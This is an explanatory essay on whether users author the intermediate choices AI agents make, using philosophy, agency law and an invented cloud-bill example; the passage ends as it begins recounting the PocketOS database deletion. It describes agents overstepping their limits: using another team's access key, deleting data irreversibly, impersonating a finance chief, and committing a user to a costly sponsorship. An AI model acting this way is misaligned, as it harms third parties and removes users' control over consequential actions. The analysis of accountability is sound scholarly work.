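# Whether users author the choices an AI agent makes while carrying out their tasks

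## Delegated tasks and the choices inside them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to plan and take a series of actions toward a goal. People now give AI agents jobs they would once have done themselves or given to an assistant. Gabison and Xian (2025) give several examples in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*: planning a trip through several destinations, shopping from a list within a budget, and drafting a policyholder's insurance claim from hospital bills, accident reports and personal emails. In each case the user, the person or organisation that gives the task, specifies the result, and the AI agent picks the hotels, the shops or the emails to quote. These are examples of intermediate choices, which are the subgoals, tools, targets and methods that an AI agent settles on between the instruction and the result.

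Most intermediate choices matter to nobody. A few cost money, destroy data or injure someone, and then people ask whose choice it was. They may be asking who authored the choice, meaning whose own choice it was, or who must answer for it by taking the blame, repairing the harm or paying damages.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. A separate program, the harness, runs the tool calls, sets the permissions and shows approval requests to the user. UT Austin's teaching slides use the example of Claude Code as the harness and Claude Fable 5 as the model. In that pairing, nothing on the disk changes until Claude Code runs a command.

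The model and the harness work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's AI agent for programming. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the text the model works from, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a request, the harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls before the user's next turn.

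The user's words make up only part of that prompt. Bolin explains that the Codex harness puts tool definitions, standing instructions, a note on file permissions and network access, and a description of the working folder ahead of the user's message. Each message has a role that determines its weight, with "system" at the top, then "developer", then "user". Text that OpenAI supplies can therefore outrank what the user typed. An AI agent's next action also depends on the results of its earlier tool calls, which the user may never have seen.

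In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests", and Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The user mentioned none of these six steps. Anthropic advises users to direct Claude Code as they would a capable colleague, without naming the files to read or the commands to run.

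The permission mode determines how many steps the user sees in advance. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user is asked to approve every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) before it happens. In auto mode, the user is not asked, and a separate automated check called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in auto mode for ordinary terminal sessions, so a user who never changes the settings may approve few or none of the steps. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. A time-stamped record like this, including the approvals, is called a run log, and it is usually the best evidence of who decided what.

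Saying that an AI agent "chose" something means only that its output fixed one option when others were open. We can ask whether the choice was the user's without settling whether a language model has intentions or anything like a mind.

### Why a short instruction leaves so much open

When people use a chat model, they take the last step themselves. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to draft an email and then decides whether to send it. Yao compares this with the instruction "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". An AI agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input from the user. The instruction does not specify whether a ticket with two stops and no refund counts as cheapest, or which card to use.

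Such an instruction is usually called *underspecified*. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the term to a request whose wording and available context together don't determine a single intended sequence of actions. The AI agent then has to assume something about what the user wants. The same words may be clear in one setting and open in another. For example, a request to book a flight leaves much less undecided when the user's employer books only refundable fares on one airline. By this standard, almost any useful instruction is underspecified to some degree.

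Users may give incomplete instructions without being careless. Gabison and Xian point out that anticipating every scenario would be far too burdensome, and people often delegate a task because they lack the time or expertise for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever receives a coarse request may have to break it down further. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that both computer science and the law of agency, which governs people acting on behalf of others, recognise the problem of incomplete instructions.

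*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research for users, sorts agents' responses to a gap in the user's instructions into asking the user a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed. Asking returns the choice to the user. Stating an assumption at least tells the user that there was a choice, though the user often learns this only when the finished work arrives.

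What the user left out also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the goal of a task, the context needed to carry it out, and the constraints on how the AI agent may do it. For each of 48 tasks, the researchers wrote a complete version and six others in which one of these kinds of information was vague or missing. They ran every version three times on each of 20 pairings of a model with a harness, for 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

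Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of constraints, including ones the AI agent had never seen, and deliberately placed forbidden tools within its reach. The 73-point figure therefore does not predict how often AI agents break rules in ordinary use. It does show that an AI agent can finish a job by a method the user would have ruled out, so a finished job is poor evidence that the user would have accepted the method.

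### An invented example: the cloud bill

Suppose a user's company rents servers and storage from a cloud provider. The user types one instruction: "Get our cloud bill down from $3,400 a month to $2,000." The six choices in this example are numbered for later reference.

| Choice | What the AI agent does | Monthly saving | Monthly bill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with the largest items on the bill | None | $3,400 |
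| 2 | Moves two servers to a smaller size | $600 | $2,800 |
| 3 | Deletes six disks attached to no server | $350 | $2,450 |
| 4 | Uses an access key found in an old file to switch off another team's test server | $250 | $2,200 |
| 5 | Cancels a support contract, incurring a one-off fee of $900 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 6 | Emails the supplier, posing as the finance chief, to have the fee waived | None | $2,000 |

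The bill meets the target exactly. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the user stated the goal to the dollar but left out nearly all the context and constraints. The user did not say which servers the company depends on, whether "our" includes the other team's machines, what the AI agent may delete, or which methods are off limits. A person reading the instruction would probably fill in some of these details without noticing they were missing. Few people would think they had to add an instruction not to impersonate anyone.

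The choices also differ in how easily the user could undo them. The user can move the two servers back to their old size if the smaller one proves too slow, but deleted disks may be gone for good, and nobody can unsend an email. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible steps, which they think call for tighter limits than reversible steps such as drafting the email. The monthly figure also leaves out the $900 fee that choice 5 triggers, which cancels four and a half months of the $200 saving. Choice 6 doesn't lower the monthly bill, and its only purpose is to get rid of that fee.

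Without choices 4 and 5, the bill falls only to $2,450, which is $450 above the user's goal. One can argue that the user asked for $2,000, and that reaching it by this route required acting on another team's server and cancelling a contract. One can equally argue that the user didn't know this when setting the goal, and might have been happy with $2,450 if the AI agent had asked.

### The parties, and the view that an AI model is a tool

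Besides the user, an AI agent has a developer, the company that trains the model, and a deployer, the company that builds or offers the product that runs it. Anthropic is both for Claude Code, but Gabison and Xian describe a market in which the companies that sell AI agents largely get their models from outside suppliers. There are also third parties who never agreed to any of this, such as the other team and the cloud supplier in the example.

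On one widely held view, an AI model is a tool, and whatever happens through a tool is the doing of the person who uses it. The user therefore made all six choices, and it was the user who shrank the servers, deleted the disks and impersonated the finance chief, just as someone who writes a rude letter with a pen is the author of the letter. Yao describes this as one of two opposing views commonly held about responsibility for harm from AI. Some people hold the user wholly responsible because they see the AI as "merely a tool executing human will", while others hold the maker wholly responsible because they count whatever the AI puts out as the maker's product. Yao thinks both views are too crude, since the harm may come out of a long exchange in which no single party settled everything.

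The tool view has some support in American law. According to Powell, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the rules on acting for others, treats computer programs as mere instrumentalities of the person using them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned similarly on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon had objected to an AI-powered browser that visited its website on behalf of users. The legal blog internetcases reports that the court treated the user as the one accessing the site and Perplexity's technology as the tool, and Perplexity avoided liability under two anti-hacking statutes. The ruling only concerns who accessed a website, so a court could accept it and still doubt that the user chose every step taken there.

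The tool view is related to a broader philosophical thesis that technology is morally neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Heyndels writes that explicit defences of this thesis are hard to find, and names Joseph Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" as the clear exception. The person using a gun or a pen, though, chooses the target or the words. The dispute is over whether the tool view still holds when the tool makes those choices itself.

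### Authoring a choice and answering for it

A bakery employee making morning deliveries is late, runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The owner was asleep at the time and had told every driver to obey the lights. Under the common law, the bakery will generally still have to pay the cyclist because the driver was doing the bakery's work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong without being at fault oneself. The driver still made the choice to run the light, even though the owner is liable for it.

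Four legal terms describe relationships like this one. A principal is a person who has someone else act on their behalf and under their control. A human agent agrees to act for a principal under those terms and can change the principal's legal position by doing so. An employee works for an employer who may direct how the work is done. A contractor, or independent contractor, agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it.

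The difference between the last two often determines who pays. As Yao explains, a principal who controls how the work is done is generally liable for the worker's wrongs, while a principal who specifies only the result generally is not. If the bakery had hired an independent courier, the cyclist would normally have had to claim against the courier. The decision to run the red light would have been the same even though a different party had to pay, which is a good reason not to infer authorship from liability. An owner can also author a choice without incurring any liability, for example by telling a painter to paint the shop black.

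None of these terms fits an AI agent directly. Powell notes that only a person can be a principal or an agent in law, so courts and scholars who apply the rules on employees and contractors to AI agents do so by analogy. For the same reason, an AI agent cannot pay the cyclist. If anyone is held responsible for what it did, it will be the user, the developer, the deployer or some other person.

Companies that sell AI agents assign responsibility for the agents' actions in their contracts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) leave the user to decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agentic features, and make the user responsible for the actions those features take on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and have the user acknowledge that actions may not "operate as you intended". A user can thus accept responsibility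 for an action they did not intend. These clauses bind the user and the company, but they do not settle what either owes to third parties, and they are not evidence that the user chose the action.

Legislators can also make someone answerable for an AI agent's choice without deciding who authored it. In Yao's account, California's AB 316 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. A user sued over the lie in choice 6 could not get the case thrown out merely by saying that the AI agent wrote the email.

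Which of the two questions matters depends on who is asking. The team whose test server went offline in choice 4 wants someone to restore it and make up for the lost work, and may not care whose idea it was. A manager deciding whether to discipline the user for misusing an access key has to find out whether using it was the user's choice.

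## What makes a choice someone's own

To decide whether the user chose to switch off another team's server, a judge needs a standard for what makes a choice someone's own. Philosophers and lawyers have used at least four: the person caused the choice, intended it, authorised someone to make it, or knowingly stands behind it. The difference rarely matters when people act for themselves. Someone who buys a loaf of bread usually starts the purchase, means to buy the bread, has the right to spend the money and stands by the purchase afterwards. When people delegate, a choice can meet some of these standards but not others.

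### Causing the act

On the causal standard, the author of a choice is whoever started the process that led to it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives a broad version in *Proxy Agency* (2017), in which a person is an agent of any event caused by something they do. By this standard, the user authored all six choices, because the AI agent would have done nothing without the user's instruction about the cloud bill.

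But other people pass the same test. The colleague who left an access key in an old file helped to cause choice 4, and so did the company that trained the model. Asking who *started* the process rules out some of them, but if the user's manager demanded the savings, the process arguably started with the manager. The bakery owner also started the morning deliveries, and nobody thinks the owner chose to run the red light.

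Ludwig also describes a stricter kind of causing, in which a person does something without anyone else's agency coming in between. Many ordinary verbs require it. You can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you. If a colleague had deleted the six disks at the user's request, the user would have helped cause the deletion, but the colleague would have done the deleting.

Whether the user deleted the disks in the example therefore depends on whether the AI agent's selection of those disks counts as someone else's agency. On the tool view it doesn't, so the user deleted them. The strict causal standard can't settle the dispute over the tool view, because we would have to settle that dispute before applying it.

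### Intending the act

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person can honestly say they didn't know they were doing it.

A single action has many true descriptions, and the person doing it may know only some of them. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints a passage in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. His one action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

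A user can give a reason if we ask, "Why are you getting the cloud bill down?" But if we ask, "Why are you deleting those six disks?", a user who hasn't read the run log can only reply, "I didn't know I was." They would have to give the same reply about the other five choices.

A person can also know what an action will do without intending that result. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house knowing that someone has poisoned the supply. Suppose he says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. He has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her definition the poisoning is not intentional, though she goes on to ask whether people can determine their intentions just by what they say about them. The man still bears some blame, which is a good reason not to make intention the only test of what someone is responsible for.

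In another of her examples, which is closer to the case of an AI agent, a man directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, reads the example as showing that whoever settles what to do next is the agent, so the builder is the man giving the orders, not the workmen who carry the doors and pillars. On this reading, a user who dictated every command to an AI agent would author the whole job, even without touching a file.

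Anscombe, though, says her director "must settle everything in a right order", while a man who is merely considering how a thing might be done can leave many points unsettled. The cloud-bill user settled one figure and left the other points unsettled.

Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record. A user's instruction is like the shopping list, and a run log is like the detective's list. An accurate record that the agent deleted six disks doesn't make the deletion part of what the user asked for.

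The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning explains what an unfinished instruction leaves to be decided. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says that plans are partial. They settle some questions about the future and so raise problems about how to carry them out. Someone who plans to visit her sister on Sunday still has to decide between the car and the train. Her decision is a subplan that fills in the larger plan, and until she makes it she doesn't intend to drive or to take the train.

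A person's other commitments limit how she can fill in her plan. Bratman's *Précis* of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls this a filter of admissibility. If she has promised the car to her son, she won't seriously consider driving. An AI agent that fills in a user's plan knows the goal but may know few of the commitments that would have ruled options out. A user who wanted to stay on good terms with the other team would have dismissed choice 4 at once.

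Intending an end doesn't include intending means that one never considered. The best support for the opposite view is Kant's principle, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensably necessary means within their power, so far as reason governs them. But this principle covers only necessary means, and smaller servers were one of many ways to save money. Even if reaching $2,000 did require cancelling the support contract, a user who discovered this could have given up on $2,000, because intending an end commits a person to either finding some acceptable means or dropping the end.

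So under the intention standard, the user authors very few of the AI agent's choices. The standard seems too strict for choice 2, since resizing two servers is just the kind of decision the user delegated.

### Authorising the act

The old legal maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* holds that whoever acts through another acts himself. It doesn't specify how to distinguish those acts from ones the other does on their own account.

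Thomas Hobbes distinguished actors from authors in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). For Hobbes, an actor speaks or acts in another's name, and the author is the person who owns those words and actions, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor has it by commission or licence from the person whose right it is. An actor who makes an agreement by authority binds the author "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". People who grant authority "without stint" own everything their representative does in their name, while people who set limits own only what the representative does within them.

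Under Hobbes's account, then, whether a user authors an AI agent's choices depends on what authority the user granted. "Get our cloud bill down" plainly grants some authority beyond its literal words, since the agent could do nothing useful if it had to stay within them, but it is hard to read as a grant of unlimited authority. The law has its own rules for interpreting such grants, but the basic question is still what the user granted.

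Ludwig's work on proxies shows how authorising differs from intending. Suppose an investor gives someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she judges best. Ludwig holds that the investor counts as buying the stocks she picks, though he doesn't intentionally buy those particular stocks. He intentionally does no more than handle his investments through her. Choice 2 looks much the same, in that the user counts as having moved the two servers to a smaller size without having thought about either of them.

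In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) agrees that the person who authorises a proxy's action is its author, provided that the proxy stays within the power granted. He adds that people can only hand over powers they have. Someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it. If the user had no right to switch off the other team's server, even an explicit instruction could not have authorised choice 4.

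Garcia-Godinez denies that anyone can authorise a wrong. If Brian kills Scott on my orders, he writes, I have not killed Scott by proxy. On this view, if the user had typed "Email the supplier as if you were the finance chief," the user could not have authorised the lie. Yet the decision to lie would still be the user's, because the user ordered that very lie. Authorisation therefore can't be the only way to author a choice. On the intention standard, a specific order makes the act the user's own, whether or not the user had any right to give it.

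Garcia-Godinez requires both a proxy and the person it acts for to be capable of intentional action. He distinguishes acting *through* a proxy from doing something *by means of* an instrument, such as a map. If a language model cannot act intentionally, an AI agent is not a proxy in his sense. We can still ask whether the user's grant covered an act, whatever the AI agent turns out to be.

### Standing behind the act

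On the endorsement standard, a choice becomes a person's own when they knowingly stand behind it. Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug and wishes that the craving would not move him to take it. Frankfurt argues that the addict makes one of his conflicting desires more truly his own by siding with it. The endorsement standard extends this idea from a person's own desires to choices that began outside the person. Hobbes comes close to this standard when he says that people who have lost the use of reason author what a guardian does for them only if they recover and judge it reasonable.

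The word "knowingly" matters because a user who is delighted to see a $2,000 bill has endorsed the bill but not the fake email, which they may know nothing about.

It can be hard to tell whether someone endorses a choice an agent made for them. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report of March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His payment shows that he still wanted to go, but it is poor evidence that he endorsed the sponsorship.

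Endorsement also comes after the choice. If an agent deletes a file on Monday night and the user endorses the deletion on Tuesday, the user takes it on from then, but had decided nothing about it when it happened. And if endorsement alone settled authorship, users could wait for the results, then adopt the choices that worked out well and disown the rest.

### The cloud bill under the four standards

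Suppose the user approved no step in advance and reads the run log the next morning. The user is pleased with choices 1, 2 and 5 and appalled by the others. One of the deleted disks turns out to have held the only copy of some old accounts.

| Choice | Causal | Intention | Authorisation | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts with the largest items | Yes | Only as "cutting the bill" | Yes | Yes |
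| 2. Moves two servers to a smaller size | Yes | Only as "cutting the bill" | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Deletes six unattached disks | Yes | Only as "cutting the bill" | Arguable | No |
| 4. Switches off another team's server | Yes | Only as "cutting the bill" | No | No |
| 5. Cancels a support contract for a $900 fee | Yes | Only as "cutting the bill" | Arguable | Yes |
| 6. Poses as the finance chief | Yes | No | No | No |

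The impersonation and the resizing of a server count the same under the causal standard, so it is little help in deciding what the user chose. It is more useful for deciding who must answer for harm, since that usually depends partly on a causal link. The intention standard distinguishes only choice 6 from the others, because that choice did nothing to cut the monthly bill and so doesn't fit the description the user had in mind.

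Authorisation sorts the choices by something fixed before the AI agent began. As one would expect, people can still reasonably disagree about whether an instruction to save money covers deleting unused disks or paying a fee to leave a contract. The user's approval of choice 5 the next morning makes the question of authority less pressing, but it can't show that the agent had that authority the night before.

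A sensible judge would apply the test of intention to what the user specified and the test of authorisation to what the user left open. The test of endorsement applies to what the user did after learning of the agent's choice.

### The case for the tool view

On the tool view, all six choices are the user's, so most of this would be unnecessary. The best philosophical defence of that view starts from the fact that people make machines. Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computer systems have no intentions of their own to act, and that their behaviour depends on the intentions of the people who design and use them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has long argued that people should not be able to shift responsibility onto AI systems, because people build them and set their goals.

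Bryson has since applied this to the idea of working *with* an AI system. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports that Evans, Robbins and Bryson think genuine collaboration requires shared intentions, moral agency and the ability to help set the objectives. The three regard AI systems as heteronomous tools, meaning tools governed by something outside themselves.

There is also a practical worry about who is responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on things the law has treated as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents don't have that legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human bears responsibility for what they do. If an AI agent can't be the author of its choices, the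 user is the nearest person who could be.

Finally, a defender of the tool view can object that the user could have said more. "Do not touch other teams' machines" is only six words. The objection is fair when the gap was obvious and easy to close. But no user could list everything they want to rule out, and leaving something off the list isn't the same as choosing it. An employer who never told the bookkeeper not to steal has not chosen the theft. The defender will answer that the bookkeeper chose it, whereas only the user could have chosen to run up the cloud bill. That answer depends entirely on the claim that the agent could not have made the choice.

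### From "not the machine" to "therefore the user"

The argument is then that the user is the author because the machine is not. This is invalid, because neither might be the author. It becomes valid if we add that every choice has an author and that the machine and the user are the only candidates, but both premises are doubtful.

The developer or the deployer could also have authored the choice, since their standing instructions can outrank the user's. So could someone who planted a command on a web page that the AI agent read. Johnson's argument mentions designers alongside users, so it supports the conclusion that at least one human is behind the behaviour, but it doesn't single out the user.

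Considering more candidates may not turn up an author, however, since nobody at the developer chose to switch off this particular server either. We also have reason to doubt the premise that every choice has an author. Suppose a man tells his dog to fetch the newspaper, and the dog brings back the neighbour's. The man didn't choose that newspaper, and we wouldn't call the dog an author in the sense that matters here. He should still return the paper and apologise. Mukherjee and Chang note that the law likewise imputes the acts of domestic animals to their owners. This doesn't require the owner to have chosen what the animal did.

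If a woman tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants, the restaurant is her choice even though nobody selects heads, because she knew both options and had accepted either one. A defender of the tool view might cite this example in reply, but the cloud-bill user had not been shown impersonating the finance chief as an option.

### The responsibility gap

We ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. He concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible, which leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

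He had in mind machines that keep learning during use. Most language models don't retrain themselves during a task, but the user often still can't predict what steps an agent will take. Mukherjee and Chang write that an AI agent's steps are partly random, so small early differences can grow into large ones. Given the same instruction about the cloud bill on another day, the agent might not impersonate anyone.

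Defenders of the tool view can reply that people who use an AI agent already know it can be unpredictable. Yao reports a related argument from legal scholarship that failures of alignment (cases where a system doesn't do what people want) are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could foresee the particular one. The reply has some force against Matthias's claim that nobody can fairly be responsible, but it doesn't make the user the author of the agent's choices. Foreseeing that something may go wrong can be a reason to take care, and a person can fail to take care without choosing what follows.

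Sven Nyholm rejects the responsibility gap, or most of it, on different grounds. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) deals mainly with automated cars and military robots. Nyholm allows that such machines have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argues that they act in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage, rather than on their own. There are therefore usually humans who can bear responsibility.

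For the user of an AI agent, the important word in Nyholm's account is "supervise". If supervision connects a machine's acts to a person, the user's connection to those acts is much weaker in Claude Code's auto mode than in its manual mode, and some of the supervision belongs to the company whose classifier reviews the actions. Nyholm's account gives good reason to look for a responsible human, but no reason to assume that this is always the person who typed the instruction.

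Lawyers who defend the tool view also reply that the law never needed a real mental state. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has always been partly a device for allocating blame and managing risk, and that courts routinely infer it, impute it or even treat it as a fiction. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and say existing doctrines can attribute the systems' conduct to identifiable human principals. This may well be a good way to ensure that someone is held liable. But a court that imputes an intention to the user is deciding who should answer for the act, and it would have no need to impute the intention if the user had actually formed it.

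### Whether the contributions can be separated

All four standards assume that we can tell the user's part from the AI agent's, but Mukherjee and Chang think that often we can't. They say modern AI systems have *fluid agency*, meaning that their behaviour is partly random, develops in response to the user, and adapts across contexts. They argue that this leads to *unmappability*, where it is impossible in practice to reliably attribute particular elements of an output to the human or the machine.

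Their main example is an AI system that researches and writes reports. A scholar's earlier prompts have stressed comparative constitutional law, and the system now adds foreign case law to a new report without being asked. The addition might be the system's initiative, or it might reflect the scholar's interests. The scholar then responds to the report, and that response shapes the next report. After several rounds, neither is clearly the source of an idea.

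They contrast this with ordinary image generation, where the picture varies but the machine always makes a picture. In the dispute over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated illustrations, the US Copyright Office could distinguish the human author's contributions from the AI's. It cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one covering only the human contributions, including the text.

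Mukherjee and Chang argue that even a perfect log could not capture where an idea came from. They propose that when reasonable efforts to trace the contributions have failed, the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent in allocating rights and responsibility. They call this *functional equivalence* and offer it as a practical default, without claiming that humans and machines are morally equal. In copyright, the person who orchestrated the work would own it. For injuries, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, or with no-fault schemes.

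The argument is persuasive for a report that a person and an AI system have passed back and forth for a week, but much weaker for the cloud bill. There, the user typed one sentence, and the log shows a separate command that deleted the disks. We need to know whether the user specified, authorized or approved the deletion, not where the idea for it came from. The instruction, permissions and approvals are usually available to check.

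Memory could make the cloud bill case harder to judge. Suppose the AI agent had kept notes from earlier sessions in which the user repeatedly approved deleting unattached disks. Choice 3 would then result partly from the user's habits, even though the user said nothing about disks this time. But influence alone meets only the causal standard. Under the authorisation standard, the earlier approvals are evidence of what the user had allowed, and we can weigh them without working out how much of the idea came from the user.

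Unmappability doesn't support the tool view either. In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a comprehensive report on market trends. The system creates several more AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the law classes all of these systems as mere instruments, but they argue that the user would probably still escape direct liability, because it depends on a deliberate act of copying and a general request is too remote from one.

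One proposal for finding the people at fault is to map the causal links between the humans and the machines, and to examine the system's goals, its capacity to predict outcomes and its safeguards. The map covers the developers and deployers as well as the user.

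## Separating what the user specified from what the AI agent chose

The standards for authorship apply to one choice at a time, but a judge usually has an instruction, a result, and perhaps hundreds of tool calls in between. Someone has to divide those calls into choices and work out what the user had settled about each one before the AI agent acted.

### Collecting the record

The judge should start with the user's instruction in its exact words and any follow-up messages. The judge then needs the standing rules that applied to the run although nobody typed them that day, such as a project file, a company policy or the harness's system prompt. The judge also needs the AI agent's permissions, meaning the tools, accounts and access keys it could use and the mode it ran in. The run log comes last.

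Yao treats the log as the main evidence in a lawsuit over what an AI agent did. For that purpose, it should also record the model's intermediate reasoning and changes in the system's state. Yao considers the alternatives unworkable because a vague instruction makes it hard to prove what the user intended, and researchers can't yet interpret neural networks well enough for a court to rely on their findings. This is probably too pessimistic about intentions, since people often leave evidence of what they meant in emails or earlier sessions. But the log has the advantage that the harness writes it during the run, before a dispute gives anyone a reason to slant the evidence.

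A log can show that a user approved a command, but not that the user read it. Whoever keeps the log may also have a stake in the outcome. Yao points out that the developer or deployer most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence, and suggests that courts count gaps in the log against the party that controlled the logging. With Claude Code, the log is on the user's own machine, so the user might be the one who deletes it. A judge can check both sides' accounts against records kept by an outside company, such as a cloud provider's list of the requests it received.

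### Classing each choice

Tool calls don't correspond one-to-one with choices. An AI agent that has decided to edit one file may need a dozen calls to find it, read it and change it. One call can also involve several choices. A command that switches off a server involves choosing what to do, which server to do it to, and whose access key to use. The judge should count a separate choice wherever the AI agent could have done something else and the user, or anyone affected, might have cared about the difference.

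Each choice then goes into one of four classes:

- A *specified* choice is one the user stated.
- An *implied* choice follows from what the user stated, in the sense that anyone who understood the request and its setting would take it to be included.
- An *open* choice is one that the words and the setting leave undecided.
- A *forbidden* choice is one that somebody entitled to set limits had already ruled out.

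The judge should also record who supplied each limit. If the only rule against deleting disks is in the deployer's system prompt, which the user has never seen, an AI agent that deletes a disk has broken the deployer's rule. The violation is a reason to examine the product but little evidence of what the user wanted.

In the cloud-bill example, the user specified a bill of $2,000 a month. Opening the bill and changing something the company pays for are implied. Each of the six numbered choices is either open or forbidden, assuming the company, like most, doesn't let staff use another team's access keys.

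| Choice | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts with the largest items | Open | The user gave no order of work |
| 2. Moves two servers to a smaller size | Open | The user asked for savings without naming servers |
| 3. Deletes six unattached disks | Open | Nobody had set a rule about deletion |
| 4. Switches off another team's server | Forbidden | The company's rules on access keys |
| 5. Cancels a support contract for a $900 fee | Open | The user set a monthly figure and didn't mention one-off costs |
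| 6. Poses as the finance chief | Forbidden | The law on fraud and the company's rules on who speaks for it |

The request left the AI agent something to decide in choice 3, because the agent could have copied the disk's contents to cheaper storage before deleting it. Some people would class the choice as implied, since unattached disks cost money and seem to do nothing, but "unattached" only describes how a disk is connected. If the company had a rule about keeping old accounts, that rule would have forbidden deleting the disk that held them, and the limit would have come from the company.

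Choice 4 is easier to classify if we consider its target and method separately. The target may have been open, since "our cloud bill" could mean the whole company's bill, but the method was not, because the key belonged to the other team.

The argument for calling choice 5 implied is that the bill would otherwise have stayed at $2,200. But the bill was at $2,200 only because of the AI agent's own earlier steps. At that point, the agent could have looked for other savings, or stopped and reported its progress.

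Choice 6 is forbidden even though nobody typed a rule against impersonation. Without some check, a judge who relies on unwritten limits like this one will end up calling every choice that turned out badly "forbidden". One check is to name the rule and whoever supplied it. If the judge can't do that, the choice is open, which means only that the user's words didn't settle it. Whether the user authorised it is a separate question.

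### Yao's four questions about a harmful step

Yao offers a shorter test for the particular step that did the damage:

1. Does the log contain a goal that came from a human?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Did the step fall within the AI agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does this if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

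The second question, whether a chain connects what the user asked for to what the AI agent did, is mostly how we tell an unauthorised means from a substituted objective. If there is a chain, the AI agent was pursuing the user's goal, perhaps by a means the user never authorised. If there is none, or if the AI agent took up a new final aim that nobody put to the user, Yao says that it substituted a different objective. The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised means, because paying was a way of getting Heyneman into the event. Yao's example of a substituted objective, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. No chain connects anything the user asked for to that content. The fourth question doesn't affect this classification, only whether the AI agent should have stopped to ask.

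The main advantage of these questions is that a judge can answer them from a log. But it is easy to answer yes to the second, because almost any act is a means to a broad enough goal. In Choice 6, the lie to the supplier served the goal of saving the company money, but not the goal of a $2,000 monthly bill. The judge should use the goal as the user worded it, and on that wording the AI agent had added an aim of its own.

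### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The database held the live data those firms were working from, and PocketOS kept it with a cloud company called Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

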